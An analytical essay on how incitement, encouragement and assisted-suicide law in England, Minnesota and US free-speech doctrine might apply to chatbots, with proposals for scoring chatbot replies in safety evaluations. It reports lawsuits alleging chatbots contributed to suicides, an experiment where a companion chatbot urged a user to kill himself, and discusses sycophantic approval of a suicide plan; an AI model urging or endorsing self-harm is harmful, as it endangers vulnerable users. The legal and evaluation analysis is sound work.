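# Incitement and encouragement law as a model for harmful persuasion by AI systems

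## How criminal law punishes words that lead to harm

Incitement and encouragement law is the part of criminal law that deals with people who contribute to a harm only by what they say. For example, one man might talk another into a robbery, or a stranger on a forum might urge someone in despair to end his life. A court then has to decide whether speaking was a crime and, if so, which one. English judges have worked on such cases for centuries. *R v Jogee* (Hughes and Toulson, 2016), the UK Supreme Court's main modern judgment on the subject, cites a highway robbery of 1672. Chatbots now raise the same question about words that no person wrote. Several American families have sued chatbot companies, alleging that a chatbot's messages helped cause a death.

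"Incitement" usually means urging others to commit a crime. In US free speech law, it covers only speech that is intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. "Encouragement" is broader and includes words or conduct that urge, support or strengthen another person's decision to do something, though the exact meaning varies by statute.

### What a prosecutor has to prove

Lawyers divide a crime into elements, and the prosecution has to prove every one. One element is an act, which can be as little as sending a message.

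Crimes nearly always require a particular state of mind too, called the mental element. The Model Penal Code, a template the American Law Institute wrote for state legislatures (reprinted in part in Open Casebook's *Appendix*), defines four grades. A person acts purposely towards a result when they consciously aim to bring it about, knowingly when they are aware that it is practically certain, and recklessly when they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it. They act negligently when they should have seen such a risk but did not. For both recklessness and negligence, the lapse must be gross. Suppose a woman sends a cruel message to a friend in crisis. If she wants him to die, she acts purposely. If she realises that he may harm himself and sends it anyway, she is probably reckless. If the danger never crosses her mind, she is negligent at most.

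Some crimes also require a result, and the prosecution must then show that the defendant caused it. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, sets out the usual steps. The harm must be something that would not have happened without the defendant's conduct, and harm of that kind must have been reasonably foreseeable. Something else may still break the chain of causation, such as another person's free choice, which is called an intervening act. A decision to end one's own life looks much like an intervening act.

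The prosecution must prove all of this beyond reasonable doubt. In a civil claim, the injured person or their family sues, usually for money, and typically has to show only that their case is more likely true than not. Negligence, a common civil claim, does not require that anyone meant harm. A family could therefore win damages over messages that would fall well short of supporting a conviction.

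### One conversation in three versions

An invented case makes the differences easier to see. A man who has lost his job and sleeps badly talks to a chatbot most nights for several weeks. He tells it that he is thinking of ending his life and, later, that he has a plan.

- **Version A.** He asks a factual question that bears on the plan. The chatbot answers it and adds nothing.
- **Version B.** He describes the plan. The chatbot agrees that it makes sense and praises him for it.
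- **Version C.** He writes that he is having doubts. The chatbot urges him to go ahead.

In the parallel case, the man plans to attack a former colleague instead, but the weeks of talk and the three kinds of reply are the same.

If a human acquaintance typed exactly these messages and meant them, a prosecutor might charge that person with a crime by any of three routes.

### Encouragement as an offence in itself

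An inchoate offence is complete once someone does the forbidden act with the required state of mind, even if no harm follows. In England and Wales, the general offences of this kind are in the *Serious Crime Act 2007*, which also abolished the common law crime of incitement. Under section 44, a person commits an offence by doing an act capable of encouraging or assisting a crime, with the intention of encouraging or assisting it. Encouragement is not treated as intended merely because it was foreseeable. Section 45 applies even without that intention, if the person does such an act believing that the crime will happen and that the act will encourage or assist it.

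Encouraging a crime can be an offence even if the crime never happens. In the attack parallel, the acquaintance in version C is guilty as soon as they send the message, even if the man reads it and does nothing. The maximum penalty is the same as for the crime encouraged, so for encouraging murder it is life imprisonment. People have a defence if they prove that they acted reasonably in the circumstances.

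The US federal counterpart is narrower. Justia's *Solicitation to commit a crime of violence* (2021) reproduces the statute, which applies to anyone who "solicits, commands, induces, or otherwise endeavors to persuade" another person to commit a violent federal felony. The attempt to persuade need not succeed, but the speaker must intend the other person to commit the crime, and the circumstances must strongly corroborate that intent. It is no defense that the listener was "incompetent or irresponsible", a rule that has some bearing on people who talk to a chatbot in a mental health crisis. The maximum sentence is generally half that of the crime solicited. The Model Penal Code's definition, quoted in a Saylor Academy textbook, extends to a person who "commands, encourages or requests" a crime with the purpose of promoting it.

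### Complicity in another person's crime

Complicity makes the speaker guilty of the crime that the listener commits. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Secondary Liability*, the guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, gives the example of one man who punches a victim while a second shouts encouragement. Both are guilty of the assault. Under the US federal statute in govinfo's *Principals*, a person who "aids, abets, counsels, commands, induces or procures" a federal offence is likewise punishable as if they had committed it themselves. According to the Congressional Research Service (2014), a conviction requires the defendant to embrace the other person's crime and consciously do something to help it succeed.

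Accomplice liability is derivative, meaning that it depends on another person's crime. According to the D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *First Draft of Report No. 22*, the prosecution must prove that the other person committed or attempted an offence. If the man in the attack parallel changes his mind and does nothing, his acquaintance is not an accomplice, whatever the messages contained.

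The prosecution does not have to prove that the encouragement worked. Hughes and Toulson explain that such proof would often be impossible, for instance where a crowd egged the attacker on and no single person's encouragement could be shown to have made a difference. The listener may even have ignored the encouragement and committed the crime for other reasons. But encouragement that has faded into mere background by the time of the crime does not make someone an accomplice. In a 1672 case, three men rode out together to rob travellers, but one turned off down another road and was not an accomplice to the robbery the other two committed later that day. Weeks of messages raise the same difficulty, since praise from the first week may count for little by the fourth.

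An accomplice must intend to encourage or assist the crime and must know the facts that make it a crime. For some thirty years before *Jogee*, English courts held that someone who joined in one crime could also be guilty of a second that he merely foresaw his partner might commit. In *Jogee*, the Supreme Court held that this was a mistake. Foresight is now only evidence, though sometimes strong evidence, from which a jury may infer intention.

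### Causing the harm

A result crime, such as manslaughter, requires proof that the defendant caused a particular harm. Under the Model Penal Code, recklessly causing a death is manslaughter, and negligently causing one is the lesser crime of negligent homicide. When the defendant's act was speech, the prosecution must prove that the death would not have occurred without the words, that it fell within the risk the speaker saw or should have seen, and that it was not too remote or accidental. Such prosecutions can succeed. In 2017, a Massachusetts court found Michelle Carter guilty of involuntary manslaughter for encouraging a friend's suicide. In *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI*, Frances (2026) and two other psychiatrists discuss the verdict as a precedent for the chatbot cases.

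Routes to liability that require less proof of the speaker's state of mind tend to require more proof of what followed. An encouragement offence like section 44 requires intention, but applies whether or not a crime follows. Complicity requires intention and a completed or attempted crime, but not proof that the words made a difference. For manslaughter, recklessness may be enough, but the speaker must have caused a death. Manslaughter therefore has the least demanding mental element for a speaker with no provable intention, which is roughly the position with a chatbot. But it also requires the most proof of causation, which is hard to show when the last act was the listener's own.

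### Why suicide needs an offence of its own

Until 1961 suicide was a crime in England and Wales, so encouraging or assisting it was also a crime, according to the UK Supreme Court's summary of the *Nicklinson* appeals on assisted suicide. The *Suicide Act 1961* ended the crime of suicide but kept it a crime to encourage or assist one. Complicity means sharing in someone else's crime, so it could no longer cover encouraging suicide. The general encouragement offences have the same gap, because section 44 covers only encouraging "an offence". So does the federal solicitation statute, which is limited to force against property or "the person of another".

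Parliament made encouraging or assisting suicide an offence in its own right. The offence was first worded in terms of complicity, and the Crown Prosecution Service's *Suicide* (2010), the policy for prosecutors, notes that for conduct before February 2010 they must prove that the victim committed or attempted suicide, unless they charge only an attempt to assist. Since then the offence has been fully inchoate, so nobody need have died or attempted suicide. The prosecution must prove an act capable of encouraging or assisting suicide or attempted suicide, and an intention to encourage or assist. The speaker need not know who the reader is, so someone who writes a website can commit the offence by intending that one or more readers will act on it. A course of conduct counts as an act, so prosecutors can treat weeks of messages as a whole rather than look for a single decisive sentence. The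 maximum sentence is 14 years, and a prosecution needs the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions. A separate offence under the Online Safety Act 2023 covers encouraging or assisting serious self-harm.

American states differ on whether soliciting suicide is a crime when no suicide or attempt follows. Under the Maine Legislature's *Aiding or Soliciting Suicide*, the crime exists only if the other person commits or attempts suicide. Under the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *Causing or aiding suicide*, intentionally soliciting a suicide is always an offence. It is a serious felony if the conduct causes a suicide or an attempt, and a misdemeanour if it does not. Pennsylvania treats the conduct as homicide only if the defendant intentionally caused the suicide by force, duress or deception. Version C would therefore not be homicide there, even from a human acquaintance who meant every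 word, unless the urging amounted to force, duress or deception.

*The Puzzle of Inciting Suicide* (2019), a law review article prompted by the Carter case, traces the inconsistency in the law on inciting suicide to a disagreement about what criminal law is for. On a utilitarian view, the state should punish people who incite suicide because doing so reduces harm. On a libertarian view, a voluntary suicide is an exercise of liberty, and even speech in favour of it has value. Many statutes punish assisting a suicide but not encouraging one, and treat assisting as a lesser crime than homicide. The article interprets this as a compromise between the two views. That interpretation seems fair, and it means that anyone applying the law on encouraging suicide to chatbots would first have to choose a jurisdiction, because there is no single rule.

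For the human acquaintance in version C, English law comes out like this:

| Route | The plan is suicide | The plan is to attack a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Inchoate offence | Encouraging suicide, complete on sending the message | Encouraging an offence, complete on sending the message |
| Complicity | Not available, because suicide is no crime | Guilty of the attack itself, if the man carries it out or attempts it |
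| Result crime | Manslaughter is arguable, if the message caused the death | Seldom needed, because complicity covers the case |

If a jury in a murder or manslaughter trial is not persuaded of that charge, it can convict the defendant of encouraging suicide instead. That offence applies only when the person who dies performs the final act. Anyone else who ends that person's life, even at their request, commits murder or manslaughter.

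### When no person wrote the message

If the chatbot takes the acquaintance's place, no person meets several of these elements. A company built and released the system, but no employee composed the reply in version C, and very likely none ever saw it. The Law Commission explains that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot be sued or prosecuted, so a court has to find a person or a company to hold responsible. The Commission warns of "liability gaps", harms for which nobody is liable, but points out that the law already leaves nobody liable for some harms caused by humans and that a gap is not always a defect.

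The conversations also differ from the speech in most earlier cases about dangerous words. *When The AI Says To Kill* (McHugh, 2026) compares them with a manual for contract killers whose publisher was sued after a triple murder in 1993 and eventually settled. The manual was the same for every reader, whereas a chatbot adapts its replies to one user, in private, sometimes for weeks, and can respond to what he has just confessed.

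So far most of the legal action has been civil. According to Frances and colleagues, there were at least ten known lawsuits against OpenAI and Character Technologies by the end of 2025, and seven of the ten users concerned had died by suicide. Ayanian's *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* describes three suits against OpenAI, one of them over a man who killed his mother and then himself. The plaintiffs claim product liability, negligence and wrongful death. Ayanian expects the negligence and wrongful death claims to depend on causation, where California courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The complaints' statements about the chatbots' role are allegations.

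Encouragement law is hard to apply to AI systems as a rule for liability because it requires a defendant with a state of mind. But it can also supply standards for testing, which doesn't require a defendant. An evaluator can run version C several hundred times with varied wording and count how often the model urges the man on. That frequency is the model's propensity. Like an inchoate offence, it depends on the message, regardless of the outcome. Whether such messages change what people do is closer to the question in a manslaughter trial. Reading transcripts cannot answer it, because measuring persuasive effect requires a control group of people who never had the conversation.

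## Which words count as encouragement

To measure how often a chatbot encourages users to harm themselves, an evaluator first has to decide which replies count as encouragement. Courts and legislatures have defined the term differently. In England and Wales, even a threat can count. Minnesota's highest court found the word so broad that punishing people for encouraging suicide violated the constitutional right to free speech. The US Supreme Court read "encourage" in an immigration statute to mean little more than soliciting or helping with a specific unlawful act.

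### Six things a speaker can do

Suppose a man is thinking of burgling a shop and talks it over with a friend. The friend could contribute in any of these ways:

| Term | What the speaker does | In the burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Information | States a fact | "The shop shuts at six." |
| Advice | Recommends a course of action | "If you're going to do it, go on a Sunday." |
| Assistance | Supplies something the listener needs | Gives him the alarm code |
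| Encouragement | Supports or strengthens the decision | "You've got the nerve for this." |
| Solicitation | Asks or urges him to do a particular act | "Do it tonight." |
| Coercion | Uses threats or heavy pressure | "Do it, or I'll tell your wife about the debts." |

The categories overlap. An alarm code is a fact, but giving it to a burglar who can't get in without it is also assistance. A store's closing time is harmless information to a customer but may help a burglar. Solicitation is nearly always encouragement too, though people often encourage an act without asking anyone to do it. Classifying a chatbot's reply by its wording alone is therefore risky. The evaluator also needs to know what the user has said he is planning and what he still lacks.

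### "Capable of encouraging"

English law on suicide hardly uses these distinctions. The offence in section 2 of the *Suicide Act 1961* requires only an act "capable of encouraging or assisting" suicide and an intention to encourage or assist it, whether or not anyone dies.

The Act does not define "encouraging" or set a minimum strength for the words. "Capable" refers to what an act could do, so the prosecution need not show that the listener felt encouraged or took any notice. Under section 2A, threatening or pressuring someone also counts as encouraging them, even though coercion is almost the opposite of encouragement in everyday English.

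Section 2A also covers acts that could not have had any effect. It treats them as capable of encouraging or assisting if they would have been capable of it had the facts been as the speaker believed. A man who urges a stranger on a forum to end her life, and means it, commits the offence even if the stranger is really a journalist who was never at risk. Similarly, the "user" in an AI test is usually a researcher or another program, so nobody is in danger, but the reply can still be encouragement.

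Because the words need so little force, the offence excludes innocent speech mainly by requiring intention. A novel with a sympathetic account of a suicide might well be capable of encouraging some reader, but its author commits no offence because she does not intend that. Under Crown Prosecution Service policy, a person who only explains the law on encouraging suicide does not commit the offence. With a chatbot, there may be no speaker whose intention could be used to exclude innocent replies, and "capable of encouraging" on its own would cover a great many of them.

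The policy does supply some gradations that the statute lacks. Prosecution is more likely if the suspect:

- pressured the victim
- encouraged several people who did not know each other
- was a stranger who provided specific information, for instance through a website
- encouraged someone who had not reached a settled decision.

Prosecution is less likely if the encouragement was only minor, if the suspect gave it reluctantly in the face of the victim's determined wish, or if the suspect had tried to dissuade the victim. Prosecutors consider these factors only once there is enough evidence of the offence, so minor encouragement still counts as encouragement in English law.

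An evaluator could use most of this list as a scale of severity, but the number of people involved is a poor measure for chatbots. A popular chatbot is bound to talk to many people in crisis who do not know each other, so their number helps estimate how much harm a fault could do, but not how bad any one reply is.

Under the policy, a person in England or Wales can also commit the offence when the death or attempt takes place abroad. In early 2026, the Crown Prosecution Service's *Man charged with encouraging suicide after death in the USA* announced a charge over a death in Louisiana during a video call. The charge is an allegation, and the announcement stressed the defendant's right to a fair trial.

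### Encouraging serious self-harm

Section 184 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* extended the same model to serious self-harm from 31 January 2024. The prosecution must prove that the defendant's act was capable of encouraging or assisting serious self-harm and was intended to do so, but the harm need not happen. "Serious" means grievous bodily harm, or severe injury in Scotland, and several lesser injuries can together meet that threshold. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

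This offence covers only communication, such as talking to someone, sending or publishing a message, or showing it to them. If the message contains a link, the linked content counts too. It makes no difference who created the content, so a person can commit the offence by forwarding someone else's message. This rule is relevant to chatbots that repeat what users tell them.

Another rule protects companies that carry messages. The provider of an internet service "by means of which a communication is sent" does not count as the sender. Parliament presumably had in mind companies whose users write to each other. Read literally, the rule might also protect a chatbot company, since it too provides an internet service. But no other user sends a chatbot's reply, so exempting the company would leave the message without a sender, which would be an odd result for a rule about carriers.

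Tyler Webb was the first person charged under section 184. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Prison term for 'legal first' prosecution*, Webb, aged 22, met a woman of the same age in an online forum about mental health difficulties. On Telegram he repeatedly told her to injure herself, and later to kill herself while he watched by video. She injured herself at his urging and on another occasion lost consciousness. In a final 44-minute call he kept pressing her to try again, but she refused and reported him to the police.

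Webb pleaded guilty, and in July 2025 Leicester Crown Court sentenced him to eight years and two months for encouraging suicide, plus one year and two months for encouraging serious self-harm. He was to serve part of the sentence in hospital because of his mental health difficulties.

There was never serious doubt that Webb's words amounted to encouragement. The prosecutors' evidence was mostly about what he knew and wanted. He had found the woman in a mental health forum, so he knew that she was vulnerable. She had already injured herself when he asked her to, so he knew that she would act on his requests. He could not claim to be fantasising or playing a role, because he had watched one attempt.

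Another early case was similarly extreme. The Crown Prosecution Service reports a 20-year sentence for a man who posed as several teenage boys, groomed a 13-year-old girl over twelve months so that he could sexually abuse her, and encouraged her to self-harm. Neither prosecution helps much in deciding whether a single approving reply in a long conversation counts as encouragement.

Parliament has already passed a replacement. Section 135 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* covers any act that is capable of encouraging or assisting serious self-harm, so it includes practical help as well as communication. Section 136 adds the rule about mistaken facts from the Suicide Act and repeals section 184. Under its reworded protection for internet companies, a provider does not commit the offence "by reason only of" providing the service that carried a message. A company has arguably done more than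 that if it built the system that wrote the message. Whether the company also had the necessary intention is a harder question.

The new offence does not cover omissions alone, so a chatbot's failure to mention a crisis line would not by itself count as encouragement. A test should therefore record missing support separately from encouragement.

The two sections do not appear to be in force yet. Under the commencement rules in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, they need regulations from the Secretary of State and, for Northern Ireland, an order from its Department of Justice. The official text of section 136 was still marked "prospective" in August 2026. In November, the Ministry of Justice announced that four sections of the Act had come into force, but these two were not among them (Powell, *MOJ circular*). Section 184 therefore seems to remain the law for now.

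An amendment in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026) would have required ministers to consult self-harm charities, mental health professionals and lawyers, and then issue guidance on the offence. The Act as passed includes no such duty for this offence, so people who talk frankly about their own self-harm to support others will have to rely on the requirement of intention for protection.

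### Why Minnesota kept "assists" and struck out "encourages"

Minnesota once had a statute much like the English one. It applied to anyone who "intentionally advises, encourages, or assists another in taking the other's own life". The Minnesota Supreme Court's decision in *State of Minnesota vs. William Francis Melchert-Dinkel* (2014) changed it.

William Melchert-Dinkel, a middle-aged man, posed online as a suicidal young nurse. On suicide websites, he answered posts by a 32-year-old man in England, in 2005, and a 19-year-old woman in Canada, in 2008. He won their trust, urged them to die, falsely promised that he would die too, and tried to persuade them to let him watch. Both killed themselves. A trial court found that he had intentionally advised and encouraged both suicides. The Minnesota Court of Appeals (2012) upheld the convictions, describing his messages as coercive and coaxing.

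The state's Supreme Court reversed them. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech outside a few exceptional categories, and the state argued that three of these applied. The court rejected the first two, speech integral to a crime and incitement, because suicide is not a crime. It rejected the third, fraud, because although Melchert-Dinkel had lied, it did not see that he had gained any material advantage.

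The state could still punish protected speech if the statute passed strict scrutiny, which requires a law to serve a compelling interest and be narrowly drawn to serve it. The court accepted that preserving life is a compelling interest. It then looked up the three verbs in a dictionary.

- To "assist" is to help, which means providing a person with what they need for a purpose. The court held that speech alone can do this, and that instructing someone in a method is an example.
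- To "advise" is to inform.
- To "encourage" is to give "courage, confidence, or hope".

The court struck out "advises" and "encourages" and kept "assists". Assisting someone's suicide means enabling it, so the court saw a direct causal link between the speech and the death. The statute also said "another", which limited the ban on assisting to speech aimed at a particular person and excluded books and public debate. The court found no such causal link in the meanings of "advise" and "encourage". A state could use those words to prosecute people for general conversations about suicide, and support for suicide, "however distasteful", is a viewpoint on a matter of public concern.

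This reasoning is not entirely even-handed, because "intentionally" and "another" limited all three verbs, but the court relied on "another" only to save "assists". It could also have read "encourages" more narrowly, as intentionally urging a particular person to kill themselves. That offence would have covered Melchert-Dinkel's messages but not the general conversations. The court would have faced a harder question, though the offence might still have failed, since urging someone towards a lawful act fits none of the exceptional categories that the state put forward.

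Justice Page agreed in his dissent that "advises" and "encourages" had to be struck from the statute, but he thought that "assists" should require something more concrete than speech, such as supplying materials. He argued that if instructions count as assistance, the court has in effect prohibited advice again and arguably made it a crime to publish books that describe suicides. The majority replied that the statute covers only speech targeted at an individual. Schoeberl (2015), in *Constitutional Law*, also argued that the decision had unconstitutionally broadened the statute.

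Page's point about overlap is good, because telling someone how to do something is an ordinary example of advice. But the majority's definition still leaves a usable test, which is whether the words supplied something the person needed.

The case then went back to the trial court, which in 2014 convicted Melchert-Dinkel of assisting the man's suicide and attempting to assist the woman's. He served almost six months in jail, according to KROC News' *State Appeals Court To Reconsider Assisted Suicide Case*. In *State of Minnesota vs. William Francis Melchert-Dinkel* (2015), the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the conviction for assisting and reversed the conviction for attempting to assist, with one judge dissenting. He had given the man detailed instructions but had given the woman no specific ones, according to KROC News' *Appeals Court Splits In Minnesota Assisted Suicide Case*. He had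 pressed her to die, and she did, but after the Supreme Court's decision, pressing someone to die was no longer a crime in Minnesota.

The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *2025 Minnesota Statutes* (2025) still notes that the two verbs are unconstitutional. Companies can commit the remaining offence of assisting a suicide. In the appeal reproduced in vLex's *State v. Final Exit*, the court relied on *Melchert-Dinkel* to uphold the conviction of Final Exit Network, a non-profit company, for that offence.

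### Soliciting a crime and publishing a manual

When the encouraged act is itself illegal, American courts have given "encourages" a narrower meaning and upheld its use in statute. *United States v. Hansen (U.S. Supreme Court, June 2023)* (The Federal Docket, 2023) describes a fraudulent "adult adoption" scheme in which Helaman Hansen promised immigrants US citizenship. A federal court convicted him under a statute that applies to anyone who "encourages or induces" a non-citizen to enter or live in the country unlawfully. Hansen argued that those words would also cover much protected speech. In their everyday sense, they might apply to a grandmother who tells her grandson, whose visa has expired, that she hopes he will stay.

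The Supreme Court rejected his challenge by seven votes to two. According to SCOTUSblog's *United States v. Hansen*, it held that the statute forbids only "purposeful solicitation and facilitation of specific acts known to violate federal law". The Court reasoned that "encourages" and "induces" have long been used in criminal law, and that by using them Congress also adopted the intent requirement that traditionally applies to solicitation and facilitation. Justice Jackson dissented, joined by Justice Sotomayor.

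The Minnesota court found "encourage" too broad in its dictionary sense, but the US Supreme Court accepted the word in *Hansen* by giving it a technical meaning. *Hansen* does not establish that Minnesota could now restore its old offence by adopting that meaning, because the holding concerns acts that violate federal law, and suicide does not. It does offer a precise definition for the attack parallel, under which the speaker must purposely ask for, or help with, a specific act that they know to be illegal. General sympathy for violence, or a remark that the colleague had it coming, would usually not meet that definition.

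*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) concerned the manual for contract killers that McHugh compares with chatbots, which was published to the general public. The victims' relatives claimed that the publisher had aided and abetted the murders. For the purposes of its argument, the publisher conceded that it had intended criminals to use the book and that the book had assisted the killer. The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit held that the First Amendment did not bar the claim. It distinguished detailed practical instruction from abstract advocacy of crime, which the Constitution protects. The publisher settled before trial, so no jury decided whether it was liable.

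The concession limits what anyone can conclude from the case, since few publishers, and presumably no AI developers, would admit to intending their product for murderers. However, the court treated published words as a form of assistance even though the publisher had never met the killer. In Minnesota, by contrast, the words must be aimed at a particular person. A chatbot's answer has features of both situations, because the product is available to everyone but writes each reply for one user, who may have just explained his plan.

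### The three versions compared

If a human acquaintance had written the three versions of the invented conversation about suicide, and meant the messages to encourage or help the man, the two legal systems would treat them as follows:

| Version | England and Wales | Minnesota since 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| A: factual answer | An offence, if the answer could help | An offence, if the answer supplies what he needs |
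| B: praise for the plan | An offence | No offence |
| C: urging despite doubts | An offence | No offence, unless the messages also instruct |

Intention would be hard to prove in version A from a single bare answer, so version C would in practice be the easiest to prosecute in England. In Minnesota, version A is the most likely to be a crime, because praise or urging is not enough there without instructions or other help.

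Neither ordering seems right by itself for evaluating chatbots, because what a reply supplies is separate from how far it supports the decision, and a chatbot can do well on one and badly on the other. A chatbot might refuse every request for instructions and still tell the man that his family would be better off. Another might warmly urge him to call someone and then answer the factual question anyway. A single score for "harmful reply" would hide this difference, so evaluators should score assistance and encouragement separately.

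In the attack parallel, version C is clearly solicitation, and version A may be assistance. Version B is less clear because it contains praise but no request. In England, it could still be an act capable of encouraging a crime. Under a statute interpreted like the one in *Hansen*, a prosecutor would have to argue that the praise was intended to bring about the attack.

### Fiction, philosophy and repetition

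Context matters most when the same words have an innocent use. A novelist might ask how her character would plan an attack on his workplace. A human expert who answers in good faith commits no offence, because he neither intends to help with a real attack nor expects one. A chatbot cannot rely on good faith in the same way, but it can consider what would make the scene convincing. That is usually the character's mood, his excuses and the people who nearly notice, and seldom a procedure that would work. A reply that provides the scene without the working details serves the novelist well enough and gives little help to somebody using the novel as a cover.

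The fictional frame should also count for less if the user has already described a plan of his own. Prosecutors used what had already happened between Webb and the woman to rule out role play, and earlier messages in a chat can be used the same way.

A philosophical defence of suicide is harder to classify, because the idea itself is the risky part. David Hume argued in an essay that suicide can be permissible. A chatbot that summarises the essay for a student is giving information about a view, which is the kind of discussion the Minnesota court wanted to protect. If the man in version C says he is having doubts and the chatbot responds with the same summary, it is answering his doubts, and it is fair to call that encouragement. An evaluator who only searches for forbidden sentences would either miss the reply to the man or penalise the reply to the student.

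According to Forbes Solicitors' *Encouraging self-harm online* (2025), the argument that chatbots merely reflect what users put in is increasingly hard to accept. This is a law firm's opinion, but section 184 gives it some support, because a person can commit the offence with words that somebody else wrote.

Repeating a user's words isn't always encouragement. Counsellors often repeat what a client has told them to show that they have understood. "You feel that nothing will change" reports the client's belief, but "You're right, nothing will change" endorses it, and only the endorsement strengthens a decision based on that belief. A rule against repeating a user's despair would make chatbots worse listeners, so the test should be whether the reply endorses the user's conclusion.

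Some replies go well beyond anything the user has said. Forbes Solicitors describe an experiment in which a man who was in no danger told a companion chatbot on the platform Nomi that he felt low. The chatbot suggested that he kill himself, and encouraged him again when he hesitated. This is close to version C, and "reflecting the user" describes it poorly.

### Agreement from a system built to please

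Version B raises the question of whether a chatbot's approval of a plan counts as encouragement if it would have approved of almost any plan. This question rarely comes up with human speakers. It arises with chatbots because developers train them partly on what users like, and people tend to like agreement.

An AI system's habitual agreement arguably does not count as encouragement. Praise from a friend who praises everything tells a person very little, and a sensible listener learns to ignore it. A system that agrees out of habit also does not seem to be aiming at anybody's death. Mere agreement would probably not be enough on a *Hansen* reading, which requires purposeful solicitation or facilitation.

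Insincerity is a weak reason not to count a chatbot's praise as encouragement. Melchert-Dinkel's sympathy was fake throughout, and the courts still had no difficulty finding that he had encouraged his victims. Praise can strengthen a decision whether or not the speaker means it, provided that the listener takes it seriously. Someone who has talked to a chatbot every night for weeks may well take its praise for a suicide plan seriously, even if he would dismiss its praise on lesser matters. Approval of such a plan is encouragement under both the English test and the Minnesota court's dictionary definition. The speaker's motive bears on intention, which is a separate element of the offence.

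Agreement should count, then, when the chatbot agrees with the man's decision rather than his feelings. "That sounds unbearable" accepts how he feels without supporting his decision, while "Your plan makes sense" supports it. Chatbots need to be able to say the first, and an evaluator who marks both as encouragement will push developers towards cold replies that may drive away people in distress.

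Evaluators can also test the excuse that a system was only being agreeable. A system that simply goes along with the user should also go along with him when he changes his mind. An evaluator can run the conversation up to the point where the man says he wants to live, and see whether the chatbot supports his doubts as readily as it supported his plan. If it urges him to go ahead, as in version C, agreement with what he has just said does not explain the reply.

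## Free speech and the requirement of imminent, likely harm

The Minnesota court struck "encourages" from the state's statute because the First Amendment protects even speech in favour of dangerous acts. An American law that punishes urging therefore usually has to fit one of a few recognised exceptions. For speech that urges crime, the main exception is incitement. The Supreme Court defined incitement in 1969, in a case about a political rally, and the definition depends largely on how soon the crime will come and how likely it is. This definition is a poor fit for a chatbot that talks to one person for weeks.

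### The Brandenburg test

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) concerned a Ku Klux Klan leader who invited a television reporter to film a rally at an Ohio farm. Twelve hooded figures, some carrying guns, burned a cross. The leader said in a short speech that there might have to be some "revengeance" if the President, Congress and the Supreme Court went on suppressing white people. Only the participants and the news crew were present. An Ohio court fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison under a 1919 law against advocating violence as a means of political reform.

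The Supreme Court reversed the conviction. It held that a state may not forbid people to advocate force or lawbreaking unless their words are "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and are likely to produce it. The test therefore requires intent, imminence and likelihood. The Court never applied it to the Klan leader's own speech. It struck down the Ohio law because the law punished advocacy of any kind, including the abstract teaching that violence is sometimes right. The Court contrasted such teaching with preparing a group for violence and "steeling it to such action".

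The test is strict because governments had used looser ones to punish dissent. In a concurring opinion, Justice Douglas reviewed the prosecutions of people who had opposed the First World War in pamphlets, newspaper articles and speeches. He was even more critical of a 1951 decision that upheld the convictions of Communists for conspiring to advocate the overthrow of the government. In that decision, the Court asked whether the gravity of the evil, "discounted by its improbability", justified the restriction on speech. Safety engineers assess risk in a similar way, by multiplying the size of a harm by its probability. Applied to speech, this approach gave the government a great deal of power, because a violent revolution would be so harmful that even a very small chance of one could justify a restriction.

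The *Brandenburg* test does not consider how serious the advocated crime is. The First Amendment Encyclopedia notes that one might have expected the Court to treat incitement to walk on the grass differently from a call for assassinations.

### "Later" is too late

In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed Gregory Hess's Indiana conviction for disorderly conduct. A sheriff had arrested him while clearing antiwar demonstrators from a street, after Hess said loudly that they would take it "later", or perhaps "again". The Court held that, at worst, Hess had advocated illegal action "at some indefinite future time". It also held that he was not advocating action in the normal sense, because he had not spoken to any particular person or group, and that the state could not punish his words merely because they had a tendency to lead to violence.

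The U.S. Supreme Court divided six to three, and the justices disagreed about what one sentence was meant to do even though they had the same short record. Justice Rehnquist wrote in dissent that a loud remark made while facing a crowd could well be an exhortation, and that Hess might have meant more or less immediate action.

Both of these cases were prosecutions, but most legal action over chatbots is civil. The U.S. Supreme Court's 1982 decision in *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware Co.* showed that the First Amendment limits damages as well as prison sentences. According to the Federalist Society, several hundred people at a local NAACP meeting in Mississippi launched a boycott of white merchants in 1966. The boycott was mostly peaceful, though there was some violence, and the merchants sued for seven years of lost earnings. Charles Evers, one of the boycott's leaders, gave heated speeches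 threatening people who broke it.

The Supreme Court held that a state may award damages for the consequences of violence but not for those of nonviolent, protected activity. It treated Evers's speeches as protected, partly because the violence in evidence came weeks or months after them. The Court indicated that violence soon after the speeches would have raised a harder question. A family that sues a chatbot company over its chatbot's words can therefore expect the company to raise the same free speech defence as an accused speaker.

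### One listener instead of a crowd

The reason for requiring imminence goes back to a 1927 opinion by Justice Brandeis, which *Digitizing Brandenburg* (Green, 2019) quotes. Brandeis wrote that if there is time to expose a falsehood through discussion, the remedy is "more speech, not enforced silence". A mob outside a jail has no time for discussion, but newspaper readers do, so the state should leave it to other speakers to answer a newspaper's falsehoods.

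In a private conversation, nobody else hears what is said, so nobody else can answer it. The man in the invented case may have a sister who would talk him out of his plan, but she cannot reply to messages she has never seen. Three weeks of such messages may bring no more discussion than three minutes in front of a mob. But unlike a member of a mob, the man can close the app, sleep on it, or tell his sister how he feels, so time still protects him to some extent, though less than Brandeis assumed.

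A long conversation also makes it unclear when the clock should start. The decisions that Green collects do not give a consistent answer:

- In 2009, a federal appeals court held that a gap of at least three weeks was too long. An animal rights campaign had posted a list of "terror tactics" online, and the government tried to link the list to later crimes.
- In 1979, a California court held that five weeks could be short enough. The speaker had offered a reward for killing or seriously injuring American Nazis at a coming event.
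- In 2002, another federal appeals court rejected a claim that games, films and websites had gradually worn down a boy's resistance to violence until he killed. It called this a "glacial process" and said that it was far from imminent.

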